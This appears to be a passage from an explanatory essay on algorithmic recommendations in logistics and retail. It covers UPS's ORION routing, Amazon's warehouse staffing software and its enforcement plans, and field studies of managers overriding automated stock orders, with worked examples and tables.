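Predicting a courier's habits helps a company estimate delivery times, but a predictable habit is not necessarily worth recommending. A courier may visit a bakery first because they know its owner leaves at nine or just because they like to buy breakfast there, and the sequence of stops is the same in either case.

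Dieter and colleagues assume that patterns shared by many drivers mostly reflect knowledge, while personal preferences differ and so tend to cancel out. This is a reasonable starting point, but it can be wrong about both shared and individual patterns. Couriers in Shanghai generally favoured nearby stops over ones that were quick to reach, and averaging does not remove a bad habit that most couriers share. It can also remove useful knowledge along with personal preferences, since only one courier may know which neighbour accepts parcels. Learning separately for each courier, as Deutsche Post does, preserves both that knowledge and the courier's bad habits.

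Better prediction will not solve this problem. *ORBITER*, which uses a language model to weigh the reasons for each possible next stop, found that the nearest order was not the most urgent in 55.4% of pickup decisions in Shanghai. It improved prediction accuracy by an average of 9.2% across four cities. But it treats the courier's actual choice as the right answer, even if that choice was a mistake.

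Changes in who delivers, or in local conditions, give better evidence. If a new courier who has never seen the old route gradually settles on the same order, something about the district probably explains it. If the previous courier keeps the pattern after moving to a different district, it is probably a habit. If an office starts opening an hour earlier, a courier who had been delaying the visit because of its opening hours should sometimes go sooner.

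A company also needs to know whether the driver's order saves time at the stops. On the 1,107 Amazon routes, drivers spent 23 minutes more on travel than the quickest order required. Service time was about 4.5 hours per route, so the drivers' order would have to make parking, finding parcels and reaching customers about 9% quicker to make up the difference. That is possible, but the released data cannot show whether it happened because they include only the planned service time for each package, not the actual time.

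The most convincing test would randomly assign districts to receive routes learned from drivers or routes computed without them, then compare total working time, late arrivals and failed deliveries. Dieter and colleagues call for a similar comparison. A company could also test one learned rule at a time, for example by recommending the school before the bakery on randomly chosen days. Higher adherence alone would be weak evidence of better routes, since software can raise adherence by recommending what people already do, as with the larger boxes at Alibaba.

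No published field trial appears to have tested whether drivers follow routes learned from drivers more often, or finish them sooner. The results on Amazon's data all come from computer tests on old routes. Deutsche Post's system shows that a large company can run on routes learned from couriers, but it doesn't answer either question.

Retraining on routes that the software recommended carries the same risk as with Alibaba's boxes. A detour around roadworks could continue for years after the road reopened, because each day that couriers follow it adds another example to the data. The company could continue to test routes computed without the learned rules, and could also regularly ask couriers why they visit a stop when they do.

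## Company efforts to make staff follow software at UPS and Amazon

Deutsche Post plans its routes around what couriers already do, but the American parcel company UPS has put more effort into changing what its drivers do. Its ORION program (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) gives about 55,000 US drivers an order for their stops each day. UPS spent years redesigning these routes, training drivers and tracking how closely they followed the software. At Amazon, warehouse managers overrode software that recommended moving workers between jobs. According to internal documents that Business Insider obtained in 2026, Amazon planned to enforce the recommendations. Amazon says the software is a limited pilot in which managers still decide.

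### Routes that UPS drivers could not use

Long before ORION, UPS engineers drew a "base route" through all the streets of each delivery area. Drivers roughly followed it, but UPS taught them to adjust it because many streets had no parcels on a given day and some parcels had deadlines. Staff loaded the vans in about the order of the route, so the next parcel was usually within easy reach.

The first version of ORION ignored the base route. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), who worked at UPS, explain in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* that it searched for a low-cost order of stops that met the delivery deadlines. To test it, a team loaded the stops from real routes onto a tablet and drove to them by car in the recommended order, simulating each delivery. After several months of tests and improvements, the team concluded that drivers could not use the routes. UPS stopped the tests and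 set a 12-month deadline to prove the idea or abandon it.

UPS had testers in a car follow every instruction from the software, which revealed problems without slowing real deliveries. The order of stops changed from day to day and did not account for how staff had loaded the van, so drivers would have spent longer looking for parcels. The software also put deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, although these customers expected their parcels early and the driver would be coming back later to collect outgoing ones. The maps put some customers in the wrong place. Drivers would have been right to reject these routes, and forcing everyone to follow them would have raised adherence but slowed deliveries.

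### Giving up a penny for consistency

UPS had few written rules about what made a good route. The team therefore took one route in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, built different versions of it by hand for many days' deliveries, and compared them. They decided to bring back the base route in a looser form. From past deliveries, they worked out a normal range of positions for each customer, such as third to tenth on the route, and charged the software a penalty for going outside it:

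cost of a route = travel and service + waiting + penalties for late deliveries + penalties for stops outside their normal range

If the penalty is 20 cents for each position outside the range, serving the customer sixteenth instead of tenth adds $1.20. Provided the change affects nobody else's range, the software makes it if it saves $2 of driving but not if it saves only $1. The method that Dieter and colleagues tested on Amazon's routes sets a fixed limit on how far a route may differ from the expected one, whereas ORION allows any difference that saves more than the penalty.

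Jack Levis, who managed the ORION project, told the Wall Street Journal that the software must sometimes "give up a penny to make the results more stable", according to Robotics 24/7's *Algorithm Will Tell All UPS Trucks Where to Go*. With 55,000 drivers working 250 days a year, a penny per route comes to $137,500 a year, and a dollar to $13.75 million. UPS estimates that one unproductive minute per driver per day costs about $15 million a year, so giving up a dollar on each route pays for itself if the familiar order saves each driver a minute of searching in the van. Some of the apparent sacrifice probably corrects for costs that the first version of ORION left out.

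The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, which can cause accidents. Even with these restrictions, on average ORION adjusted the base route better than drivers did, mainly by returning to the same neighbourhood less often. In one example, it cut 30 miles from a driver's route. During a demonstration ride in 2007, UPS's vice president of industrial engineering stopped halfway and asked whether the company had spent years "telling our drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it".

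### Training drivers and tracking adherence

In 2008, UPS tried ORION on every route at a delivery centre in York, Pennsylvania, with about 20 drivers. Because the test covered the whole centre, a gain on one route could not hide a loss on another. Overall performance did not improve at first, even though the routes were usable. The centre showed significant benefits only after UPS corrected its maps and other data and trained the drivers and their managers. UPS made these changes together, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from drivers following the routes more closely.

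Seven hundred people worked full time on the national rollout. They spent an average of six working days preparing each route, down from an early estimate of 17. Every driver took two demonstration rides before having to follow ORION, and managers played a computer game in which they tried to order stops better than the software. Levis told the mapping company Esri that deployment took about twice as much effort as building the system.

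UPS used the percentage of time that drivers followed ORION as an early sign of success, because a few weeks were too short to measure performance reliably, according to *Looking Under the Hood* (2016), a case study by BSR, which advises companies on sustainability. The case study also reports that performance fell significantly at some sites once the deployment team left. UPS blamed the way local managers judged drivers. These managers still compared each driver with past results on the same route, so a driver who beat last month's figures looked successful even if ORION's route would have been much shorter. UPS switched to comparing drivers with the best computed route.

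The rule for when a team could leave a centre may have contributed to the drop in performance afterwards. Holland and colleagues write that a centre had to show a set level of improvement for at least two weeks before the team moved on. Performance varies from week to week for reasons such as weather and the number of parcels. A team that leaves after two good weeks will tend to leave at a high point, so the following weeks will look worse even if drivers change nothing. UPS could have checked for this by comparing performance after the team left with the average over its whole stay, not just the final two weeks.

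### Drivers' objections and the 85% target

Teamsters for a Democratic Union (TDU), a reform group within the drivers' union, collected some of drivers' more specific complaints in *Meet ORION* (2014). Drivers said ORION sent them the wrong way down one-way streets and told them to deliver on both sides of divided roads that they could not cross. They also said it did not account for weather, accidents or closed roads, and that on many routes they had to deliver bulky items early to make room to move in the van.

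According to TDU, drivers could depart from the planned order if necessary, but UPS wanted them to follow it 85% of the time. Managers called in drivers who fell below this target or drove more miles than ORION had projected. The union contract did not recognise either target.

How much freedom the other 15% gives a driver depends on what UPS counts. Moving one stop to another place in a 120-stop route usually breaks three planned legs, so if UPS counts legs, six such moves use up the allowance. If it counts stops served in their exact planned position, a driver who leaves the first parcel until last scores zero, because every stop is then out of position.

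In 2016, UPS told the trade newspaper Transport Topics that it encouraged drivers to use their own judgement, for example by making an extra stop nearby when they were ahead of schedule. "The drivers can do some things that ORION can't do," Levis said in *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. Holland and colleagues also acknowledge that some drivers can do better than the software.

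An 85% target allows some judgement, but makes it risky for the drivers who have most reason to use it. A driver whose area has bad map data may need to depart from the route far more often than a colleague elsewhere, and will be called into the office for it. TDU advised drivers who received senseless instructions to refer the problem to management, then "work as directed" and record who had told them to. A driver who does this protects their job and raises the adherence rate, even if the route wastes an hour. Field staff could send a puzzling route to UPS's operations researchers by pressing a key, but this would help to fix such errors only if drivers reported them.

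TDU gathered complaints to help drivers defend themselves, so its article does not show how common the problems were. Holland and colleagues write that only a small percentage of drivers and managers still disliked ORION, but their paper gives no adherence rate. These accounts are also about a decade old, and the 85% target may no longer apply. In 2016, ORION set the route before the driver left, and UPS planned to let it recalculate during the day. This would change what adherence means, because a driver who departed from the morning's route could receive a new one and be following the software again.

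### What ORION saved

UPS put the total cost of developing and deploying ORION at $295 million. By December 2015, it reported cumulative savings of $320 million. The better-known figure of $300–400 million a year was a projection of savings once all 55,000 drivers were using the system, which UPS expected to happen by the end of 2016.

The projection is consistent with the savings reported up to then. The number of drivers using ORION rose from 1,697 in 2012 to 38,456 in 2015. If drivers joined evenly through each year, the reported $320 million comes to about $6,600 per driver per year, compared with $5,500–7,300 in the projection. The projected saving of 100 million miles a year is about 7 miles per driver per working day, and BSR reports that routes already using ORION had become 6–8 miles shorter.

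Most of the projected savings must come from drivers' time, because fuel accounts for only about a tenth of the total. UPS expected to save 10 million gallons a year, worth $30 million at $3 a gallon. Saving time saves money only if UPS pays for fewer hours or drivers deliver more parcels in the same hours. An internal finance group with no stake in the project verified the savings, which makes it less likely that the ORION team counted time that saved UPS no money.

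It is harder to know what would have happened without ORION. UPS monitored each centre before, during and after deployment, but each centre had to update its work measurements and check its base routes before it could start. Some of these preparations might have saved money without any new routing software. Local planners also used ORION's estimates to divide parcels more evenly between vans and to improve the base routes, which helped explain why savings continued to grow in the second year. These benefits came from the project, but not from drivers following a recommended order of stops. Since the rollout took years, UPS could have randomly selected which of the ready centres went first and compared them with those still waiting.

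### Amazon's staffing recommendations

Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing software makes recommendations far more often than ORION did. It recalculates staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed jobs to busier ones, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026). The pilot focuses on loading parcels into outbound carts.

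Internal Amazon documents projected annual savings of nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million, about $28 for each hour saved. Amazon called these numbers inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. Unlike UPS's $320 million, these savings are projected, not observed.

A second Business Insider report, in July 2026, described managers ignoring the recommendations, asking engineers to turn off the automatic controls and finding other ways around them. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of that report, gives several of their reasons. Managers complained that the software recommended staff cuts after a brief dip in parcels and took workers away from urgent jobs. One said that automatic staffing changes made parcels circulate around the warehouse instead of going through the first time. Another asked whether the software knew that Henry, a tall, heavy worker, was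 "way better at chasing" than a small 67-year-old colleague (quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, 2026).

Other overrides probably reflected a conflict of goals. Some managers wanted to keep extra workers to protect their own area's output, since giving one up could make that area fall behind while another benefited. The internal documents also describe overstaffing and "hidden" hours, which managers created by editing time records. UPS had a similar problem when local managers judged drivers by the old measures, so it changed the measures. Amazon could likewise lower an area's output target whenever the software takes a worker from it, because enforcement alone would leave managers responsible for the effects of a decision they had not made.

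Amazon's software could also penalize changes, as UPS's does. If walking between two jobs takes 4 minutes, a worker sent away during a 10-minute lull can do only 2 minutes of useful work before starting back. Software that reconsiders staffing every three minutes will detect many such lulls. Counting the walking time, or waiting until a shortage has lasted for a few checks, would remove some of the recommendations that managers object to.

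### The plan for hard enforcement

Amazon staff wrote that good recommendations were necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits weakened even the best models. The company planned to limit how far managers could depart from the software, and one of its measures of success for 2026 was fewer manual changes to staffing. One planning document read, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to Shopifreaks. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager agreed within minutes to suspend it.

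Amazon told Business Insider that the report's premise was wrong. The company said it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information, and that managers still made the final staffing decisions. It said the quotations came from an early planning document and a few managers in a feedback channel for the pilot, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

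Much of this reply is compatible with the documents. A company can leave decisions to managers during a pilot and still plan to restrict them later. Amazon is also right that a feedback channel will attract complaints, so the messages show why some managers objected but not how often managers override the software. Even a published override rate could be misleading. If the software repeats a rejected recommendation at every check, a manager who keeps one worker in place for half an hour could appear to have overridden it ten times.

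### Can Amazon measure accuracy without enforcement?

A stronger argument for enforcement, made in one of the internal documents, is that Amazon cannot truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. This is wrong for some of the software's predictions. If the software predicts that 900 parcels will reach a loading area in the next half hour, Amazon can count how many arrive, whether or not the manager moves any staff. The count may depend somewhat on staffing in earlier stages of the warehouse, but the company can record that too.

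The argument is stronger for the effects of moving workers. If a manager keeps a worker in place, nobody sees what the recommended move would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. Recommended moves also depend on one another. The software may move one worker from packing to loading and another from sorting to packing. If only the first move happens, packing is short of staff, and a good plan looks bad because the manager carried out only half of it.

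If Amazon enforced every recommendation at every site, it would learn how its warehouses perform under the software's plan, but it could no longer see how they perform when managers can overrule the plan.

A made-up example shows why Amazon needs both. Suppose the software recommends 100 moves in a week. Eighty save 10 minutes of labour each, while the other 20 respond to brief lulls and add 30 minutes each.

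| Who decides | Moves carried out | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full enforcement | 80 good, 20 bad | 200 minutes |
| Managers reject 60 moves at random | 32 good, 8 bad | 80 minutes |
| Managers reject all 20 bad moves and 40 good ones | 40 good, 0 bad | 400 minutes |
| Managers reject only the bad moves | 80 good, 0 bad | 800 minutes |

In the second and third rows, managers override the software equally often, but enforcement would more than double the saving in one case and halve it in the other. A drop in overrides is therefore a poor measure of success. If Amazon looked only at weeks when it enforced the software's recommendations, it would see a saving of 200 minutes and might conclude that the software worked, without learning that managers would save more time if they could override it.

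### Randomising enforcement

Amazon could get both figures by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers override them on the others. The difference in results would show how much enforcement helps or hurts. The trial at Peru's environmental agency similarly compared managers with an algorithm.

Randomising whole shifts would suit this software better than blocking individual overrides, which Zalando did with prices, because linked moves need to happen together. Randomising by the hour would give Amazon more comparisons, but one hour's staffing affects the next. If enforcement takes too many people away from loading at ten o'clock, parcels may pile up at eleven, when the manager is back in charge, and the backlog would be wrongly attributed to the manager's decisions. Amazon could reduce this error by enforcing for several hours at a time and excluding the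 first hour after each switch from the analysis.

Alternating shifts would not show what happens when enforcement becomes permanent. Managers might learn to work with it, or they might stop watching for problems they can no longer fix. To find out, Amazon would need to choose some sites at random for continuous enforcement and compare them with sites where managers kept control. With few pilot sites, one unusually busy or badly run warehouse could distort the result, so combining the two designs would be safer.

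Managers should also be able to record an objection during enforced shifts, even though the move goes ahead. Amazon could then compare these disputed moves with similar ones on shifts where managers could overrule the software. If enforcing disputed moves usually helped, the managers were probably being too cautious. If it helped except during brief lulls, the company would know which recommendations to fix. This comparison would be less precise than the one between whole shifts, because each move affects the others.

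The results should include late parcels, repeated handling and injuries as well as hours worked. Otherwise, a site could seem to save labour by rushing its staff or leaving work for the next shift.

### What forced adherence would hide

An override can reveal a fault in the software. Managers complained that workers could not accept new jobs while systems synchronised, and that managers could not reassign idle workers. If a company removes the override button and does not replace it, these faults remain but show up less in the data. UPS's early routes had faults of this kind, which its testers found because they were free to say that the routes did not work.

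Enforcement may also lead managers to hide deviations. Managers were already hiding hours by editing time records, and those who cannot reject a move have more reason to do so, or to falsely report that a worker is busy. The official adherence rate could then reach 100% while the records became less accurate. Because the software needs accurate data on who is working where, its recommendations could also get worse. Amazon is testing a separate system, Right Station Link, which uses wearable devices to track when support staff check in and how long they work, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) tests system for warehouse staff to track check-ins*. Such tracking might expose some hidden hours, but it would not show why a manager thought the extra worker was necessary.

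Some of what managers know could go into the software, such as each worker's measured speed at a particular job. Using that speed would be fairer and more accurate than judging Henry and his colleague by their size and age. Other conditions, such as a jammed conveyor, may last only minutes and never reach the database, so Amazon would still need to let managers stop a move at once and give a short reason that the company could check afterwards.

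## Managers who change automated stock orders

Supermarkets have automated much of their ordering with software that forecasts sales of each product, checks how much stock is left and proposes an order. Someone at the store can usually change it. Some managers improve the orders and others reduce profits. A shop can tell which more easily than a delivery company can, because it later sees how much it sold.

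### Spreading deliveries over the week

At five stores of one supermarket chain, managers regularly brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, found this pattern in records covering 19,417 combinations of product and store. The software was designed to minimise costs, but it left out the labour of unpacking deliveries and filling shelves.

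Suppose the software orders 300 cases for Wednesday and 600 for Friday, and the staff on each day can shelve 450. If each case takes a minute to shelve, a manager who moves 150 cases from Friday's order to Wednesday's avoids 2.5 hours of extra work on Friday, which saves €37.50 at €15 an hour. If a case costs €20 and holding stock costs 25% of its value per year, keeping 150 cases for two extra days costs about €4. Software that counts the holding cost but not the labour saving will never propose this change.

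The managers' changes depended on the size of a case relative to demand, the available shelf space and how uncertain demand was. If the managers had just been following a habit, they would have had little reason to treat products differently. These features affect how much work a delivery causes and how likely a shelf is to run empty, so the managers were probably allowing for both. In an earlier version of the paper, van Donselaar and colleagues (2007) concluded outright that store managers add value.

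The researchers then estimated how each product feature affected the timing of managers' orders and used the result to adjust the software's proposals. The method draws on management coefficients theory, which holds that experienced managers are about right on average but inconsistent, so a rule fitted to their past decisions can outperform them. The adjusted orders spread the work more evenly than the managers' own orders had, with about the same amount of stock. The contestants in Amazon's routing challenge had weaker evidence because they measured only how closely they had copied the drivers.

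### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

Buyers at an American car parts retailer did worse when they overruled their software. The software used local car registrations, weather and sales history to flag slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores. Buyers kept flagged parts more than half the time, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

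In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer to test buyers' decisions to keep parts that its software recommended removing. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, some stores kept these parts, while other stores, chosen at random, removed them.

The buyers' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall because most parts were mature or in decline, and overrides of those lost money. For products new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%.

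When a part is new, the software has no sales history to learn from, but buyers can get information from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts they order directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see which parts fail before independent shops do. Buyers told the researchers that they often discuss these failures with suppliers. These conversations add much less for an old part, because the software already has years of sales data.

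The retailer knows a part's age in advance, so it could let buyers override the software on new parts and restrict overrides on old ones. The experiment did not cover parts that the software recommended keeping but buyers would have dropped.

In a follow-up experiment that changed what people could override, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let buyers at a spare-parts chain adjust the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm then used to calculate stock. These adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with using the software alone.

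The gain probably did not come mainly from new products, because only 521 of the 17,476 products (3%) listed in the web appendix by Kesavan and colleagues were in the growth stage. Unless those few earned far more than the rest, the buyers must also have made better decisions about established products, where overrides had done harm in the first experiment.

One possible reason is that buyers who adjust a forecast only have to supply what they know. A buyer who hears that a certain pump often fails can raise expected sales from 8 a year to 12, and the algorithm can still recommend removing the pump because it isn't worth its shelf space. A buyer who refuses to remove the pump has to weigh demand, margin and storage costs without help. Ibrahim and colleagues apply a similar idea when they propose asking people only for information the algorithm lacks. But the two field experiments also involved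 different decisions, so the change in what buyers could override may not explain the whole difference.

### Vending machines and extra work

Workers who stock vending machines have to do the work of any change the software recommends, which gives them a reason to refuse even good advice. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi tested an algorithm that chose the range of drinks at a company operating in the Tokyo area. Every week, the algorithm picks products for each machine, then uses the sales to update its estimates before choosing again (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology [HKUST], 2023). In simulations, it increased revenue.

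In the field experiment, workers were reluctant to follow the advice even though they had incentives to increase sales. According to HKUST, the main reason they gave was the extra work. An algorithm that learns by trying products is likely to recommend many changes, and each one means loading a different drink. Some of those changes benefit the company mainly through what it learns from them, which doesn't increase the worker's sales that week. High-performing workers were more likely to ignore the advice, perhaps because their own selections already sold well.

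Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used the predictions as the algorithm's starting values. A simplified version shows what this does:

estimated weekly sales = (2 × starting value + total sales so far) / (2 + weeks of sales)

The 2 gives the starting value the same weight as two weeks of sales. For example, if a new tea really sells 30 cans a week, the algorithm might start at 20, while a worker predicts 35.

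| | Starting value 20 | Worker's prediction of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any sales | 20 | 35 |
| After 1 week | 23 | 33 |
| After 8 weeks | 28 | 31 |

The worker's opinion counts most when the company has no sales data, and counts for less as data arrive. If the worker is wrong, the sales data gradually correct the mistake, which doesn't happen with a permanent override.

With these predictions included, some workers followed the advice, and high performers were now more likely to follow it than others. HKUST suggests involving workers in the design of algorithms. Workers may have followed the advice partly because they felt consulted, but the advice had also changed. If a worker expects the tea to sell well and the algorithm now recommends it for that reason, the worker can follow the recommendation without changing plans. Higher adherence would then resemble the rise at Alibaba when the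 software began recommending the boxes that packers already used. To separate the two effects, a company could ask all workers for predictions but use only a random half of the predictions.

### Overriding the software where it is most accurate

Store managers may also override the system on the wrong products. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field study Liang Xu presented in 2022, found that managers often delayed when the system recommended ordering and rushed to order when it did not. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

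Managers departed from the algorithm's recommendations most when the algorithm was precise, which is when following it helped most. They were more inclined to accept its recommendations when demand was unstable and hard to forecast, even though their own judgement was most valuable then. The study calls this the "compliance trap" and suggests that managers rely on themselves when the task seems easy and on the software when it seems hard.

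This complicates the lesson from the car parts. A retailer that allowed overrides only where sales data are poor would prevent many harmful changes, but managers are least inclined to make changes there, so it might also have to ask them what they know about those products.

### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Managers can order badly even when they know the demand distribution exactly. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, tested this with the newsvendor problem, a standard problem in which a seller must buy newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. In one version, their subjects, MBA students at Duke University, bought an imaginary product for 3 francs, sold it for 12 and threw away whatever was left. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300.

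Ordering one more unit earns 9 francs if somebody buys it and loses 3 if nobody does. It pays as long as the chance of selling that unit is above 25%, because 25% of 9 equals 75% of 3. The best order is therefore 225, which covers demand 75% of the time. The general rule is

probability that the order covers demand = (price − cost) / (price − value of a leftover unit)

If the product costs 9 francs instead of 3, the formula gives 3/12, or 25%, and the best order falls to 75. Average demand is about 150 in both cases, but the best order is well above it when the margin is high and well below it when the margin is low.

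Each subject made 15 decisions at each cost and saw the actual demand after each one. Davis and Flicker repeated the experiment at two other universities in 2021 (*Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, 2023).

| Average order | Cost 3 (best order 225) | Cost 9 (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 33 subjects | 176.7 | 134.1 |
| Cornell University, 40 subjects | 196.3 | 131.3 |
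| University of Texas at Dallas, 40 subjects | 177.5 | 134.5 |

Subjects ordered too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. Schweitzer and Cachon calculated that the average orders would reduce expected profit by 5% for the high-margin product and 61% for the low-margin one. The percentages differ because the errors were similar in size but the low-margin product's potential profit was much smaller.

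Most of the obvious explanations predict errors in only one direction. People who dislike risk or waste should order too little of both products, and people who dislike turning customers away should order too much of both. Two other explanations each fit the observed orders on their own. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring and insufficient adjustment. Or they may dislike a gap between their order and actual demand, even when the order was sensible at the time.

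A second experiment ruled out fear of losses as the cause of the pattern. Schweitzer and Cachon raised demand to between 901 and 1,200 for some subjects, so that even the worst order made a profit. The average orders were still too low for the high-margin product (1,093 instead of 1,125) and too high for the low-margin one (1,022 instead of 975). All 44 subjects had studied the newsvendor problem in a course the year before.

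Orders did not improve significantly over the rounds in either experiment. Davis and Flicker also cite earlier work that found the same pattern among professional purchasing managers. But practice may help under other conditions. The University of Alabama's *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a more recent paper by Deck and co-authors, "Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions".

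### Random errors that do not cancel out

Su (2008), in *Bounded Rationality in Newsvendor Models*, showed that noisy choice alone can produce errors of this kind. The model uses the logit choice rule and scores each order by its expected profit. Suppose a subject buying at 3 francs considers only five possible orders, and k is 0.002 per franc.

| Order | Expected profit in francs | Probability of choosing it |
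|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 75 | 564 | 13% |
| 150 | 903 | 25% |
| 225 | 1,017 | 32% |
| 300 | 906 | 26% |

The best order, 225, is also the most likely one, but the average order is only 196 because three of the possible errors are below 225 and only one is above it. When the product costs 9 francs, most of the possible errors are above the best order of 75, so the average order is 104. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the subject was drawn towards the average demand of 150, although the rule does not use average demand.

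Noise is probably only part of the explanation, because it explains the averages better than individual choices. If subjects chose among quantities from 1 to 300 by this rule, an average of 177 would require so much noise that about a third of orders would exceed 225. In the first high-margin round of the original experiment, 26 of the 33 subjects ordered much less than 225 and four ordered exactly 225, so at most three ordered more. Subjects also repeated their previous order 64% of the time, which would be very unlikely if they chose afresh at random in every round.

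If managers consistently lean towards average demand, a retailer can predict the direction of uninformed overrides. Managers will tend to reduce a correct proposal for a high-margin product and increase one for a low-margin product. A manager who does the opposite is more likely to have a particular reason. However, Schweitzer and Cachon's subjects received no recommendation, so their experiments do not show how much of this tendency remains when software proposes the right quantity.

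### Ordering less after selling out

Shop managers can wrongly cut automated orders when they mistake sales for demand. Suppose a supermarket opens for ten hours and sells its last ready meal after six, having sold 18. At that rate, it could have sold about 30 over the full day. Good forecasting software allows for the missing hours and proposes 30, but a manager who sees 18 sales may think this is far too many and cut the order. The shelf then empties early again. Researchers call this mistake censorship bias, because sales figures leave out any demand after the stock runs out.

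*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* looks for this mistake in 20,787 decisions about packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. Staff reduced 8.6% of the orders. Other things being equal, they were 1.9 percentage points more likely to cut the order for a product that had sold out in the past week. Managers received a fixed salary and a bonus based on the store's annual profit, so they had no obvious financial reason to leave shelves empty.

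After a manager cut an order, the estimated probability of selling out was 37% if the product had also sold out recently and 15% if it had not. This gap overstates the harm from cutting orders after a stockout, because some products sell out repeatedly whatever managers do. The paper's model accounts for this, and its coefficients suggest that roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from the recent stockout itself, although the combination of a stockout and a cut still added to the risk.

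Managers also tended to cut proposals that were large compared with the past week's orders. This comparison influenced them more than a recent stockout did, and the pattern resembles the anchoring in the laboratory, with usual orders in place of average demand. Cuts to unusually large proposals were not clearly more likely than other cuts to leave the shelf empty, and some of those proposals may have been too large.

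The researchers used records from two more stores to simulate what would have happened if the software had blocked certain cuts to orders. Managers there made 842 cuts, and the product sold out after 154 of them.

| Cuts the software refuses | Number refused | Followed by a stockout | Increase in profit from sales | Increase in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | 0.60% | 4.10% |
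| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | 1.34% | 3.58% |
| Made within a week of selling out | 128 | 51 | 1.05% | 1.02% |

Profit per unit averaged 4.14 times the holding cost, so the percentages in the last two columns are not directly comparable. After adjusting for this, refusing managers' cuts to orders soon after a stockout brings in over four times what it costs. Refusing small cuts prevents more than twice as many stockouts as that but loses money, because most small cuts avoided unnecessary stock.

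Even the best of these rules would have refused 77 cuts that did not lead to a stockout. Some of those managers may have known that demand was about to fall. Instead of refusing a cut, the software could warn the manager that the product sold out recently and show its estimate of the lost sales. The simulation cannot show how managers would respond to a warning or a refusal.

Zalando's experiments with price overrides show one way to test such rules on real decisions. Before randomly blocking overrides, Huelden and colleagues predicted how each manager's price would change the profit margin compared with the algorithm's price. They could then compare blocked and unblocked overrides of similar predicted quality. In the first experiment, the benefit of blocking shrank as predicted quality rose, which helps a company decide where to stop blocking. A supermarket could rank proposed order changes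 in the same way. But the ranking will be least reliable for managers with private information, because a forecast that doesn't account for a new fashion or a local festival will also undervalue an override based on it. A company should therefore also let through a random share of the overrides that look worst.

### When an override carries information

A manager's override carries information about demand if it helps predict sales better than the software's forecast alone. Shops can check this more often than delivery companies can. Suppose the software proposes 100 units and the manager orders 120. If customers buy 110, the original order would have lost 10 sales, and if they buy 90, the extra 20 units were unnecessary. In both cases, the company can work out what would have happened with the original order, provided that a fuller shelf does not itself attract customers.

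Reductions are harder to check. If the manager orders 80 instead of the recommended 100 and sells 60, the company knows that 100 would have left even more unsold. But if all 80 sell, it doesn't know whether customers would have bought 81 or 100. The manager may have been wrong only in these sold-out cases, so a company that drops them from its analysis will make reductions look better than they were. Instead, it could estimate the lost sales from the time the shelf emptied, or deliver the recommended quantity for a random share of reductions.

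A company can look for signs that identify good overrides in advance. An override is promising if a manager increases the order for a new car part after talking to its manufacturer, but doubtful if a manager returns to the usual order just after a product has sold out. If managers give reasons, specific ones help most. A manager who writes "festival on Saturday" is making a prediction about a particular day, whereas one who writes "too many" is only repeating the decision.

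The supermarket managers who moved their orders to quieter days knew how long it took to fill the shelves. They did not need any information about customers that the software lacked. A test based on demand alone would have counted their changes as mistakes. A company can learn about shelf-filling time from an override only if it also records the hours its staff work.

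## Route advice that asks car drivers to help the whole road network

A navigation app that tries to relieve traffic may ask a driver to take a route that is a few minutes slower so that other drivers arrive sooner. The driver is free to ignore this advice, whereas a supermarket that improves its orders keeps the extra profit and can tell its managers what to do. Most apps avoid this problem by giving each driver the quickest route available. Two trials in the Netherlands and one by Google in ten American cities have tested advice that takes other drivers into account.

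### Two roads to the city

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city every morning. The ring road always takes 1 hour. The direct road takes 1 hour when all the drivers use it and proportionally less when fewer do, so it takes 30 minutes with half of them. The economist Arthur Pigou used a similar example a century ago.

If drivers care only about their own time, they all end up on the direct road, because it is quicker as long as anyone is still on the ring road. Every trip then takes 1 hour. This is a user equilibrium, a state in which no driver can arrive sooner by being the only one to change route.

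A system optimum is the division of traffic that makes the total travel time of all drivers as small as possible. With a share x on the direct road, the average time in hours is

average = x × x + (1 − x) × 1

which is smallest when x is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take an hour, for an average of 0.75 hours, or 45 minutes.

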